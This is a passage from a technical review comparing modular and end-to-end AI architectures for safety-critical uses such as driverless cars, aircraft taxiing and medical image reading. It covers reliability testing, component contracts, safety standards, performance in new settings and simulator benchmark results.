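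Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, so such distances are now achievable. However, those miles cover many versions of the software, and the formula assumes that the system stays the same. An update can cause failures in scenes that the old version handled, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each update.

Aviation sets even stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. In one program they examined, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the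 program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

### What simulation changes

Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a system. Cheap computing has removed that limit for software. A thousand simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, can complete 30 million hours of testing in about four months.

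Simulation tests a self-driving car only in the situations the simulator includes. If no simulated pedestrian ever pushes a bicycle across a dark road, a billion simulated hours won't reveal whether the car would hit one. The simulator also has to present each situation as often as it occurs on real roads. If overturned lorries appear ten times too rarely, the estimated rate of crashes into them will be ten times too low.

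A modular design makes simulation easier. Engineers can test a separate planner on made-up object lists, which are easy to produce and vary, whereas a single network needs realistic camera images. The lists must contain realistic mistakes, because a planner that does well on perfect lists may still fail when a detector keeps changing an object's label.

The formula also leaves out everything engineers know about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from 2025, one contributor objects that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. The more realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already have. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car is practically free of dangerous failures, and think that if it isn't, it fails once in 10 million hours. Their confidence would then reach 95% after about 7.5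 million failure-free hours, a quarter of the time in the standard calculation. They have to justify the 90% with evidence gathered before the car drives, and tests and proofs for individual modules are an obvious source.

### A contract for a taxiing aircraft

Engineers can use contracts to turn evidence about modules into evidence about a system. A contract states what a module may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. For example, a detector's contract might guarantee that its distances to vehicles are wrong by at most 2 metres in dry weather. The planner's contract assumes this accuracy and guarantees a real gap of at least 3 metres, which the planner achieves by keeping the reported gap at 5 metres or more. If both modules meet their contracts, the car stays at least 3 metres from other vehicles in dry weather.

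The planning team can prove its half of the contract without analysing the detector's network, and the detection team has a specific error limit to test against. Contracts also limit the harm from entanglement, because a planner that is safe for any error up to 2 metres doesn't depend on one detector's particular pattern of errors. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) recommends this approach because verifying a whole system at once is probably intractable.

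*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) works out such a contract for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

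The researchers first checked that the controller keeps the aircraft safe when the network makes no mistakes. They then assumed that the network could report anything, and had software work backwards from each unsafe outcome to the reports that would cause it. In the simplest version, position and angle each have three ranges. "On the line" means within 2.7 metres of it, and "straight" means within about 12 degrees. The controller responds to the nine possible reports as follows:

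| Reported position | Reported as turned left | Reported as straight | Reported as turned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | Steer right | Steer right | Go straight |
| On the line | Steer right | Go straight | Steer left |
| Right of the line | Go straight | Steer left | Steer left |

If the aircraft is 5 metres to the right of the line and has turned 20 degrees to the right, only steering left is safe, so the contract allows only the three reports that lead to steering left. The network may wrongly report that the aircraft is on the line, as long as it reports the turn to the right. If the aircraft is to the right of the line but pointing straight, going straight is also safe, and the contract allows six of the nine reports.

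The contract therefore tolerates many mistakes, but not all the ones the network makes. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured its errors on 11,108 images. One version of the network reported the correct range for the aircraft's position 60% of the time when the aircraft was well to the right, and the correct range for its angle 52% of the time when it had turned right. If the two kinds of error are independent, then when both conditions hold, the network gets both ranges correct in only 31% of cases but satisfies the contract in 74%. In the remaining 26%, the aircraft would break one of its limits, at least in the simplified model. A well-steered aircraft should seldom be both well to the right and turned right.

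Nobody can prove that the network keeps its half of the contract, because the network is too complex and nobody can describe mathematically everything the camera might see. Engineers can instead test it on labelled images, or add a monitor that watches its reports and stops the system when they could lead to an unsafe state. The monitor doesn't know the aircraft's true position, so it has to be stricter than the contract. It guarantees safety if the model of the aircraft is right, but the probability of a stop approaches 100% as the aircraft keeps taxiing. A more accurate network delays this. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies a statistical method called conformal prediction to the same task. This method replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, as long as new images resemble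 the ones engineers used to calibrate the method.

### Proving one part and testing the rest

Contracts can also save testing time when engineers can prove what happens in some conditions. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *ScenicProver* on a simulated emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. They assumed that the radar's maker guarantees its accuracy for cars above a certain width, and that the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. If both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because the median can be wrong only if at least two readings are wrong in the same direction.

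Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated scenes, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could show that the system kept a safe distance in at least 94.59% of scenes. Testing without the guarantees gave a minimum of 91.55% in the same time. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the minimum was 99.81% with the guarantees and 99.61% without them, so using them cut the highest failure rate consistent with the tests from 0.39% to 0.19%.

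These are real savings, but the braking system might still fail in about one scene in 18, which is nowhere near one failure in 10 million hours. The proofs also depend on the makers' guarantees and on an assumption about how well the brakes work. The braking study used simple stand-ins for sensors, which added errors to the true distance. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis stays manageable only if a system has few interacting components and their failures affect one another in simple ways. A braking system with three sensors meets that condition more easily than a car in city traffic.

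### How road-vehicle standards split a requirement

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. For software, the grade determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it, but sets no failure rate for them to measure. IEC 61508, the more general standard on which ISO 26262 is based, recommends statistical testing. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, it also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

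ISO 26262 lets engineers split a grade D requirement between two parts if each part could meet it alone. They can develop both parts to grade B, or one to C and the other to A. They can also develop one part to grade D and the other under ordinary quality management, with no safety grade. For example, if a car must brake for a stationary vehicle ahead, engineers could develop a camera channel and a radar channel to grade B each.

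In return, the two parts must be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to look for single causes that could disable both, and for ways a fault in one could spread to the other. Two copies of the same program don't qualify, because they have the same bugs.

Splitting a requirement between a grade D part and an ungraded part suits a general model with a checker. The checker meets the whole requirement at grade D, so the carmaker can use a general model that nobody could certify by itself. This works only for requirements that the checker can enforce alone, such as keeping enough distance to stop. If the checker relies on the model's own list of objects, it is hard to argue that the two are independent.

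Engineers have to establish independence mainly by analysis. As with Mobileye's two channels, measuring it would take as long as testing the whole system.

### Rules for learned models and their updates

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation, like the emergency braking in the Florida crash of 2016. In 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, says that ISO/PAS 8800 requires safety analysis in every phase of development, but that it and related standards lack specific provisions for foundation models. ISO/PAS 8800 is also provisional, and ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years.

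Aviation had no equivalent by mid-2025, when two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, were still drafting a joint document, ED-324/ARP6983. They planned to start with models that finish their training before entering service, which avoids having to certify a system that keeps changing.

In the US, a significant update to an approved medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2022 law lets manufacturers get planned updates approved in advance. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, they should submit a description of the changes, a method for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For instance, a company could get permission to retrain its scan-reading model on images from a new scanner and release the updated model if it passes agreed tests.

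Checking retrained models against agreed tests favours narrow models. A manufacturer can list most of what a tumour detector must still do after retraining, but the tests agreed for a general model may not cover every ability that retraining changes.

### Harm when every module works

A system can meet a standard and still be unsafe if the standard leaves out something important. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that a driverless car could meet every US federal safety standard and still drive into a wall, because the standards didn't cover automated driving. Contracts can have similar gaps. The taxiing contract requires an aircraft to stay close to the centre line, so an aircraft could hit a baggage truck parked on the line without violating the contract.

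The main objection to relying on evidence about modules is that an accident can happen without any module failing. Leveson built a theory of accidents around this objection, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing enforced a necessary limit on the system's behaviour, whether or not any component failed. Engineers map who or what controls each part of the system, including operators, managers and regulators, and then ask how each control action could cause harm, for instance by coming too late, not coming at all or stopping too soon.

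In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI and argues that a system can be safe without highly reliable parts. For example, aviation weather forecasts can be wrong, but this is usually acceptable because pilots get updated measurements and are trained for sudden changes.

In the Tempe crash of 2018, the car's classifier performed badly. The safeguards behind it also failed together, though none malfunctioned, because each relied on a protection that wasn't there. The one-second delay before hard braking was reasonable only if the operator was watching the road. Switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking made sense only if Uber's software could brake in an emergency, and relying on the operator made sense only if the company made sure that operators paid attention. The delay would have passed a test against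 its specification. Analysts using STAMP would have asked who could stop the car during that second, and would have included the managers responsible for supervising operators in their analysis.

Accidents in which every module works belong to the last term of Mobileye's 2016 theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume is close to zero. Suppose that five modules each fail in one scene in a billion, but that the system fails in one scene in a million even when all of them work. The theorem's limit on the failure rate is then

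2 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

The last term accounts for 99% of the total, so even perfect modules would barely reduce it.

Contracts can remove part of this term. In the braking study, Vin and colleagues proved that if every module satisfies its contract, the car keeps its distance. This rules out failures where modules meet their specifications but the specifications don't fit together, though not hazards that nobody wrote down. To show by testing alone that those hazards cause harm less than once in 10 million hours, engineers again need to test the whole system for 30 million hours. Evidence about modules therefore shortens the test only as far as people trust the list of hazards to be complete.

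### A model without a complete specification

General models have the opposite problem, because engineers often can't write down what the model should do. Dobbe argues that safety requirements have to start from the setting where people will use a system, and that engineers should then derive requirements for each part. But developers build a general-purpose model before they know most of its uses, so they have nothing definite to derive its requirements from.

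Dobbe connects this with Leveson's "curse of flexibility". The strength of materials limits what engineers can build out of steel, but the main limit on software is how much complexity people can understand. Large AI models are an extreme case, because even their developers don't understand them well. Dobbe concludes that simpler models would be better for many safety-critical settings.

The paper is a policy brief that argues from principles and doesn't compare failure rates. Its criticism applies best to models that anyone can use for anything. A driving network, by contrast, has a known setting, so engineers can write requirements for the car as a whole. Dobbe's claim that reliability isn't necessary for safety also allows for a general model inside a system that keeps the model's mistakes from causing harm.

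In simple cases, a single network can have the same contract as a module. The taxiing contract allows exactly those reports that make the controller steer safely, so engineers could require a network that goes straight from image to steering to choose one of the same safe commands, and test it on the same labelled images. This is possible because two numbers describe the aircraft's situation. A street has too many road users for anyone to list the safe commands for every arrangement. Engineers can still write a useful partial specification for a separate detector there, but a single network may have no inner part to which such a requirement applies.

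The same lack of structure makes it difficult to analyse faults in advance. One standard method, failure mode and effects analysis, lists how each part could fail and what would follow. Another, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Pitale and colleagues give three reasons why these methods fit foundation models badly:

- A part of such a model rarely just works or breaks. Its output drifts away from what it should be.
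- Millions of numbers interact inside the model, so engineers can't trace a clear chain from cause to effect.
- The model's behaviour depends on context and on earlier inputs, while the methods assume stable behaviour.

HySAFE-AI, an adapted method of fault analysis, examines blocks inside the network, such as the encoder, which compresses the camera images, and the trajectory planner. It translates the usual categories of fault into AI failures. For example, an "incorrect value" can become a hallucination, such as a car detecting a pedestrian who doesn't exist. Experts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. Hallucinations caused by storing the network's internal values less precisely to save memory scored 9 × 7 × 4 = 252.

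Pitale and colleagues then added safeguards, including a monitor for uncertain predictions, a check against the laws of physics and an arbiter that selects a path. The score for those hallucinations fell to 63, entirely because the experts lowered their rating for difficulty of detection from 4 to 1. With the safeguards in place, they gave all eight failures in the analysis a 1, the best possible detection rating. One of those failures was outdated training data, for which the remedy was regular retraining.

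The method helps find places where a network needs protection, and its use led to a proposal for a general model with separate checks. But the improved scores are expert judgements about how well those checks will work, and measured performance has been less encouraging. In the tests on NVIDIA's Alpamayo model, the best checker missed two of nine unsafe plans and raised false alarms on about a fifth of the safe ones.

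## Which design copes better with new settings and rare cases?

Engineers can test a system only under conditions they can find or simulate. After approval, it may have to work in a new setting, such as another city or a hospital with a different scanner, or handle a very rare event, such as a lorry lying on its side across a motorway. These problems need different remedies. A new scanner changes every image, but the hospital can collect as many examples as it needs. An overturned lorry affects very few drives, and the engineers may have no recordings of one.

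### Retraining half a system for a new scanner

An eye-scan reader shows how a split system can move to a new setting. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a specialist should see the patient. Optical coherence tomography produces these scans using near-infrared light.

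The system works in two stages. A tissue network labels each point in the scan as one of 15 classes, such as a retinal layer, a pocket of fluid or an image artefact. A referral network receives only this tissue map and produces the diagnoses and the recommendation. Scans vary because scanners produce different images and the same disease looks different in different patients. A single network has to learn both kinds of variation together. In the two-stage system, the tissue network handles the differences between scanners and the referral network handles the differences between patients.

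The researchers trained the tissue network on 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissues in about three of the 128 slices. They trained the referral network on the tissue maps of 14,884 scans with confirmed referral decisions. They then tried the system on scanners from two other makers:

| Scanner | Test scans | Wrong referrals at first | New scans with outlined tissue | Wrong referrals after retraining |
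|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 997 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Second maker's | 116 | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Third maker's | 61 | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

On the original scanner, the two best retina specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% when they worked from the scan alone. On the second maker's scans, the tissue network wrongly identified extra retinal layers because the images looked unfamiliar, and nearly half the referrals were wrong. Retraining the tissue network on old and new scans together reduced the error rate to 3.4%. That figure represents four errors, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%. The researchers left the referral network unchanged and needed no confirmed referral decisions for the new scanner.

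De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go straight from scan to referral. Its error rate on the original scanner was also 5.5%, so splitting the task didn't affect accuracy there. That comparison doesn't show how much new data the single network would have needed for another scanner. The tissue map has the same weakness as an object list in a car. It gives each point only one label, and the researchers acknowledged that some diagnoses may need more information.

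Splitting a system into modules saves retraining only when a change leaves some modules unaffected. A new camera in a car mostly affects the detector. A new city may bring unfamiliar vehicles, which affect the detector, and different driving habits, which affect prediction and planning. Engineers may then have to retrain every module.

### General and specialist models at other hospitals

Developers of general models say their models adapt more easily to new places. Medical imaging research provides some of the measurements that their claims about driving lack. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million ordinary images, to outline growths in the bowel, breast and skin. They kept its original weights and trained additional ones, about 2.7% as many as full retraining would adjust. They compared the adapted model with two specialist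 networks trained from scratch.

The Dice scores below are twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the areas of the two outlines. A perfect match scores 1.

| Test images | Adapted general model | Better of two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel, same source as training | 0.888 | 0.880 |
| Bowel, another training source | 0.868 | 0.883 |
| Breast, same source as training | 0.803 | 0.824 |
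| Bowel, outside collection | 0.769 | 0.738 |
| Bowel, another outside collection | 0.698 | 0.632 |
| Breast, outside hospital | 0.713 | 0.655 |
| Breast, another outside hospital | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Skin, outside collection | 0.925 | 0.917 |

The general model scored highest on all eight outside test sets, although one of them duplicates images from another. Its lead on the outside skin collection is smaller than the difference Kutlusan and Li saw between two runs of the same training. The specialists usually drew more precise boundaries. The general model was also more likely to miss a small growth altogether, which is a worse mistake in screening than an imprecise outline. In one outside bowel collection, it outlined nothing in 10 of 380 images, all of which contained a growth, while one specialist did so in one image and the other in none.

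The specialists started from random weights, so the test mainly shows the value of broad training beforehand. Engineers can also use a broadly trained model in a split system. The adapted DINOv2 produces an outline, much as the tissue network in the eye-scan system does, so a general model could produce the outline and leave the diagnosis to a separate network.

Two other comparisons found much larger gaps. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

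| Task and model | Home data | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, specialist | 0.999 | 0.629 at both sites |
| Tuberculosis, MedSigLIP | 0.800 | 0.976 and 0.907 |
| Diabetic eye disease, RETFound | 0.983 | 0.697 |
| Diabetic eye disease, MedSigLIP | 0.985 | 0.915 |

MedSigLIP is a general medical model trained on many kinds of images with matching text. For tuberculosis, *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) compared MedSigLIP, without further training, with a network trained on one collection of chest X-rays. The network's score fell sharply on X-rays from outside that collection. After the researchers removed images that might appear in more than one collection and retrained the network, it still scored only 0.733 and 0.678.

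The outside collections were easy for MedSigLIP because everyone in them without tuberculosis had a normal X-ray. In the home collection, half of the people without tuberculosis had some other illness, and MedSigLIP scored 0.953 at distinguishing tuberculosis patients from healthy people but 0.647 at distinguishing them from people with other illnesses. On X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals, it scored 0.331 at distinguishing tuberculosis from pneumonia, which means it rated the pneumonia patient as more likely to have tuberculosis in about two of every three pairs. It may partly have been detecting illness in general. The specialist model had trained on patients with other illnesses and could distinguish them from tuberculosis patients in the home collection, but elsewhere it did poorly even at distinguishing tuberculosis patients from healthy people.

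Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, trained a small classifier for diabetic eye disease on the output of each pretrained model, leaving the model itself unchanged. They trained on photographs from India and tested on photographs from France. On the French photographs, RETFound, a large model trained only on retinal images, scored below the 0.745 achieved by a small model trained on everyday pictures. MedSigLIP's lead may be partly due to its receiving images with four times as many pixels.

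RETFound's specialised training gave it little advantage on familiar data either. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2026), in *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models*, compared it with models a tenth of its size that were first trained on everyday pictures. The smaller models matched or beat RETFound on three of four retinal tasks, with test images from the same collections as the training images.

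*Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found another apparent weakness in general models. It tested two general medical models and three specialists on finding bowel injuries in accident victims' CT scans. When patients had an intact bowel but an injured liver, spleen or kidney, the general models correctly cleared 33% and 50% of them, while the specialists cleared 55% to 88%. But the specialist that cleared 88% found just 41% of the real bowel injuries, while the general models found 79% and 91%. Across all alarm thresholds, the general models separated the two groups at least as well as the specialists, so some of the difference probably came from the thresholds chosen. The scans came from one collection covering 23 hospitals, so this wasn't a test on outside data.

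Specialist models don't always lose much performance in new settings. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, classifiers trained on one large X-ray collection lost only 0.9 to 2.7 AUROC points at other institutions. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology* reviewed 51 studies that predicted a genetic feature of bowel cancer from tissue slides. The median score was 0.910 for general pathology models and 0.879 for specialists, a difference that could be due to chance. General models therefore often do better on outside data, but their advantage varies and seems largest where the specialist was trained on a narrow collection.

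Either kind of model also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Akhtar and colleagues set thresholds at which four pretrained models caught 95% of tuberculosis cases in one collection, then applied them to four other sets of images. The models still caught 95% in only four of the 16 tests, and in two of those four the model flagged almost everyone. So a hospital that installs a general model still needs its own labelled scans to set the threshold.

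### A thousand rare hazards

Local data can't help with an event that no one has recorded. In their 2024 post, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagined a car that fails once in a million hours and has to fail a tenth as often. Its failures come from 1,000 hazards, each of which occurs once in a billion hours. A million cars each drive an hour a day, so the fleet meets about one hazard a day. Every time a hazard causes a failure, engineers retrain the network, which then handles that hazard and gets no worse at anything else. Removing the required 900 hazards at one a day would take 900 days, and the post puts it at around three years.

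But the fleet won't meet a new hazard every day. After engineers have fixed 500 of the 1,000, half of the hazards it meets are ones that the network already handles. With k hazards left, the next new one takes 1,000/k days to appear on average, so the total is

1,000/1,000 + 1,000/999 + … + 1,000/101 ≈ 2,298 days

or about 6.3 years. The first 100 fixes take about 105 days, and the last 100 take almost two years.

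The result depends heavily on the number of hazards. If the same overall failure rate came from ten hazards, removing nine of them would take less than three weeks. If it came from 100,000 hazards, each a hundred times rarer than in the original example, removing 90% of them would take about 630 years. In that case, fixing hazards one by one is too slow to work, and the system has to handle most hazards it has not encountered before.

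A general model promises to do this by applying what it learns from one hazard to similar ones. Retraining can also create new failures, as the negative flips in image classifiers and language models show. Let r be the average number of hazards that each fix removes, minus the number it creates. Cutting the failure rate tenfold then takes roughly

1,000 × ln(10) / r days

| Effect of each fix | r | Time to cut the failure rate tenfold |
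|---|---|---|
| Removes one hazard | 1 | 6.3 years |
| Removes ten similar hazards | 10 | 7.5 months |
| Removes ten and creates five | 5 | 15 months |
| Removes one and creates one half the time | 0.5 | 12.6 years |
| Removes one and creates one | 0 | Never |

A general model can therefore do much better than narrow ones even if its updates introduce some new hazards, as long as each lesson applies to enough other cases. But the formula treats all hazards as equally rare and harmful, and a new hazard could be worse than the ones it replaces.

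One fix to a narrow model can also remove several hazards. Suppose the 1,000 hazards are 40 unusual objects that can each appear in 25 road situations. If a separate detector learns to recognise an overturned lorry in one situation, it should recognise it in the other 24, and the planner may already be able to avoid any large obstacle. Each fix then removes 25 hazards, so the tenfold improvement takes about three months. The tissue map gave the eye-scan system the same advantage. This advantage disappears when the hazard involves something the interface leaves out, such as a traffic worker's gesture.

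Stein's paradox suggests that a general model may learn quickly about rare hazards that resemble one another but still handle one badly if it is unlike the others.

### When a camera fails

A failed sensor can make every scene unfamiliar to a driving system. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested two end-to-end driving networks, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions, including bad weather, poor lighting, distorted images and sensor failures. When cameras failed, UniAD stopped detecting anything, while ST-P3 reported objects that weren't there.

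These failures need different safeguards. UniAD's empty object list looks the same as the list for an empty road, so a checker that relied on it would let the car drive on. A simple test for usable camera images would catch a complete camera failure, though perhaps not a lens half covered in mud. ST-P3's false objects could make a car brake sharply for no reason. A monitor might detect them if they appear and vanish from one frame to the next, or if radar shows nothing in the same place.

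The thesis also describes a separate model trained to predict, from each network's intermediate outputs, how much more dangerous its driving had become. This model worked in mild conditions after training on severe ones, but failed badly in severe conditions if it had been trained on mild ones. Outputs from the networks' earliest stages, nearest the camera, were the most useful for prediction.

Separate camera, radar and lidar detectors may lose less performance when one sensor fails, because losing the camera, for example, doesn't change the inputs to the other two. The module that combines their results must still work without the camera detector's output. The thesis tested two jointly trained networks but no system of separate detectors, so it can't confirm this advantage.

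### Failing without warning

A dead camera is at least easy to notice. It is harder to tell when a working camera shows something that the model never learned to recognise. Many classifiers turn raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of class i = e^(score i) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … + e^(score n))

Suppose a detector has three classes, vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and a horse walks onto the road. If the scores are 5, 1 and 0, the detector reports a vehicle with a probability of 98%. If the scores are −5, −9 and −10, because the horse resembles none of the classes, the probability is still 98%. The formula that converts scores into probabilities uses only the differences between them and always divides 100% among the three classes. A narrow model outside its operating domain can therefore assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

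General models can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that confidently labelled an apple-shaped object in an artificial X-ray as a prosthesis. Broader training reduces the number of unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't ensure that the model will flag those that remain.

One practical advantage of a narrow model is that engineers can often write down its operating domain. Hospital software could read the scanner's name from each file and reject scans from unapproved scanner models, which would have stopped the eye-scan system from giving wrong referrals for nearly half the patients on the new scanner. This check can't detect a disease that was missing from the training scans, because the file doesn't list the patient's disease.

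Disagreement between models can give a more general warning. The eye-scan system used five copies of its tissue network, which produced five very different maps on scans from the second maker's machines. After retraining, they agreed on most structures. De Fauw and colleagues suggested using such disagreement as an automatic quality check. But models trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer, as happened with the language models that made the same mistakes.

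Correcting a model's confidence works less well in a new setting. Poyrazer and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number chosen so that, for example, predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. With this correction, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points on the Indian photographs and 8.6 to 14.9 on the French ones.

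Another possible signal comes from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared a measure based on these maps between home and outside collections of X-rays. Across all findings, the median was 1.60 at home and 1.59 in one outside collection, but it fell by 0.11 to 0.23 for five of six individual findings. A hospital would have to monitor each finding separately to notice the change.

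Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't measure danger directly. In a test on plans from NVIDIA's Alpamayo, the detector of unusual camera images missed most of the unsafe plans and flagged some safe ones. Such a detector may flag a harmless but odd-looking lorry on the verge and miss an ordinary pedestrian who steps into the road.

False alarms are also a problem because unfamiliar inputs are so rare. Suppose one input in a million is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of these but flags one in 1,000 familiar inputs. In a million inputs, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one correct alarm. A hospital could easily have a radiologist read one extra scan in 1,000. A car that checked ten camera images a second would have a false alarm about every 100 seconds, far too often to pull over each time.

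## What measured comparisons and safety records show

An ideal comparison of the two designs would use the same sensors, training data and roads, and change only the architecture. Simulator studies come closest. Road safety records reflect how companies operate as well as what they build, and the best hospital trials compare software with doctors instead of with other software.

### A checklist and eight older autopilots

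*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, from October 2026, is a literature review with no driving experiment. It proposes a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law requires every decision to be traceable. Each "yes" gives a point to one or more designs, and the design with the most points is the recommendation. The author applied the checklist to ten published systems from 1989 to 2023 and compared the recommendations with the builders' choices. Four matched exactly, and the author counted three more as partial matches.

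The scoring makes it almost impossible for a pure end-to-end design to score highest. A modular design can earn up to seven points and a hybrid six, but an end-to-end design can earn only one point for each of two training methods. The four systems that the checklist matched exactly were all modular or hybrid, and it matched none of the six end-to-end systems exactly. Even if it had matched all ten, that would show only that the checklist predicts what engineers build, not that they chose the safer design.

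*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) is closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers tested four end-to-end systems on simulated manoeuvres that an earlier study had used to test four modular systems, including Baidu's Apollo. They placed other vehicles near the minimum distance for going safely, so a good driver should go in some cases and wait in others.

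Both kinds of system failed, but the end-to-end ones failed in more ways. At crossings with a yield sign, three of the four modular systems sometimes waited safely, but none of the end-to-end systems did. Three end-to-end systems and one modular system were too cautious to change lanes even when it was safe. Some end-to-end systems also ran red lights or drove off the road. All four end-to-end systems, and Apollo among the modular ones, failed in some situations despite handling harder versions of them. These results favour modular design, but the end-to-end systems were research models with top speeds of 4 to 6.5 metres per second, and newer ones drive much better.

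### Which designs lead in simulators

The closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive tests driving systems on 220 short simulated routes. In the results Aghajanzadeh and colleagues compiled in October 2026, a camera and lidar network called TFv6 leads with a driving score of 94.7 out of 100 and succeeds on 82% of routes. UniAD scores 45.8 and succeeds on 16%.

Every system in that table is end-to-end, so the ranking can't show whether end-to-end systems beat classical pipelines, which *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as still dominant in deployed cars. Hand-written rules also contributed to the score of the leader, TFv6, because it learned by imitating a rule-based driving program that gets its information directly from the simulator.

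Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that the benchmark's standard controller often steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the network's steering. On a ten-route subset, UniAD scored 53.4 with this help and 19.8 without it, while a similar network, VAD, scored about 52 either way. A dummy program that followed the route at 5 metres per second without using its sensors scored 48.6. A middling score on this subset is therefore weak evidence that a network can drive.

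NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge used a different kind of simulator, which reconstructs real streets from recordings and renders what the cameras would see wherever the car goes. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the entry that came third, ahead of most entries built on foundation models. They started with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps a car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead but can't turn at junctions. They retrained 5% of its parameters to improve its steering, partly on situations its own mistakes had led to. A hand-written rule limits the car's speed based on the model's estimate of where the vehicle ahead is.

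The table shows their results on 433 practice scenes. A system fails a scene if it causes a collision or leaves the road or the route. The last column gives each system's score on NAVSIM, which Gao and colleagues treat as an open-loop test.

| System | AlpaSim score, out of 1 | Scenes failed, of 433 | NAVSIM score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 35 | 88.5 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 63 | 88.6 |
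| openpilot, before retraining | 0.377 | 247 | 82.0 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 217 | 93.7 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 245 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 299 | 89.5 |

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score of the six but failed half the AlpaSim scenes. Only the top two had trained in AlpaSim, so part of their lead comes from familiarity with its images rather than from their design.

Removing the speed rule's limit for the vehicle ahead raised the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision from 15 to 76. None of the changes Gao and colleagues made to the final training had much effect on these collisions, which stayed between 12 and 18. When they passed the network's plan straight to the car's controller, Lao Siji did no better than py123d_garage. This is good evidence for combining a learned model with a simple rule. However, the rule depends on the model's own estimate, so it fails if the model overlooks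 the vehicle ahead. It also does little about crossing traffic, which the car hit in most of its left-turn collisions.

On HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, the leading systems' scores are too close to separate them. In *DriveZero*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) report 46.6 for a camera-only system from the carmaker Xiaomi. Gao and colleagues measured 46.1 for WA-JEPA, 46.0 for Lao Siji and 45.7 for py123d_garage. The leading systems in these simulators all learn to plan a path from camera images, but they differ in how they train their parts and how much they rely on rules.

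### Where the errors come from

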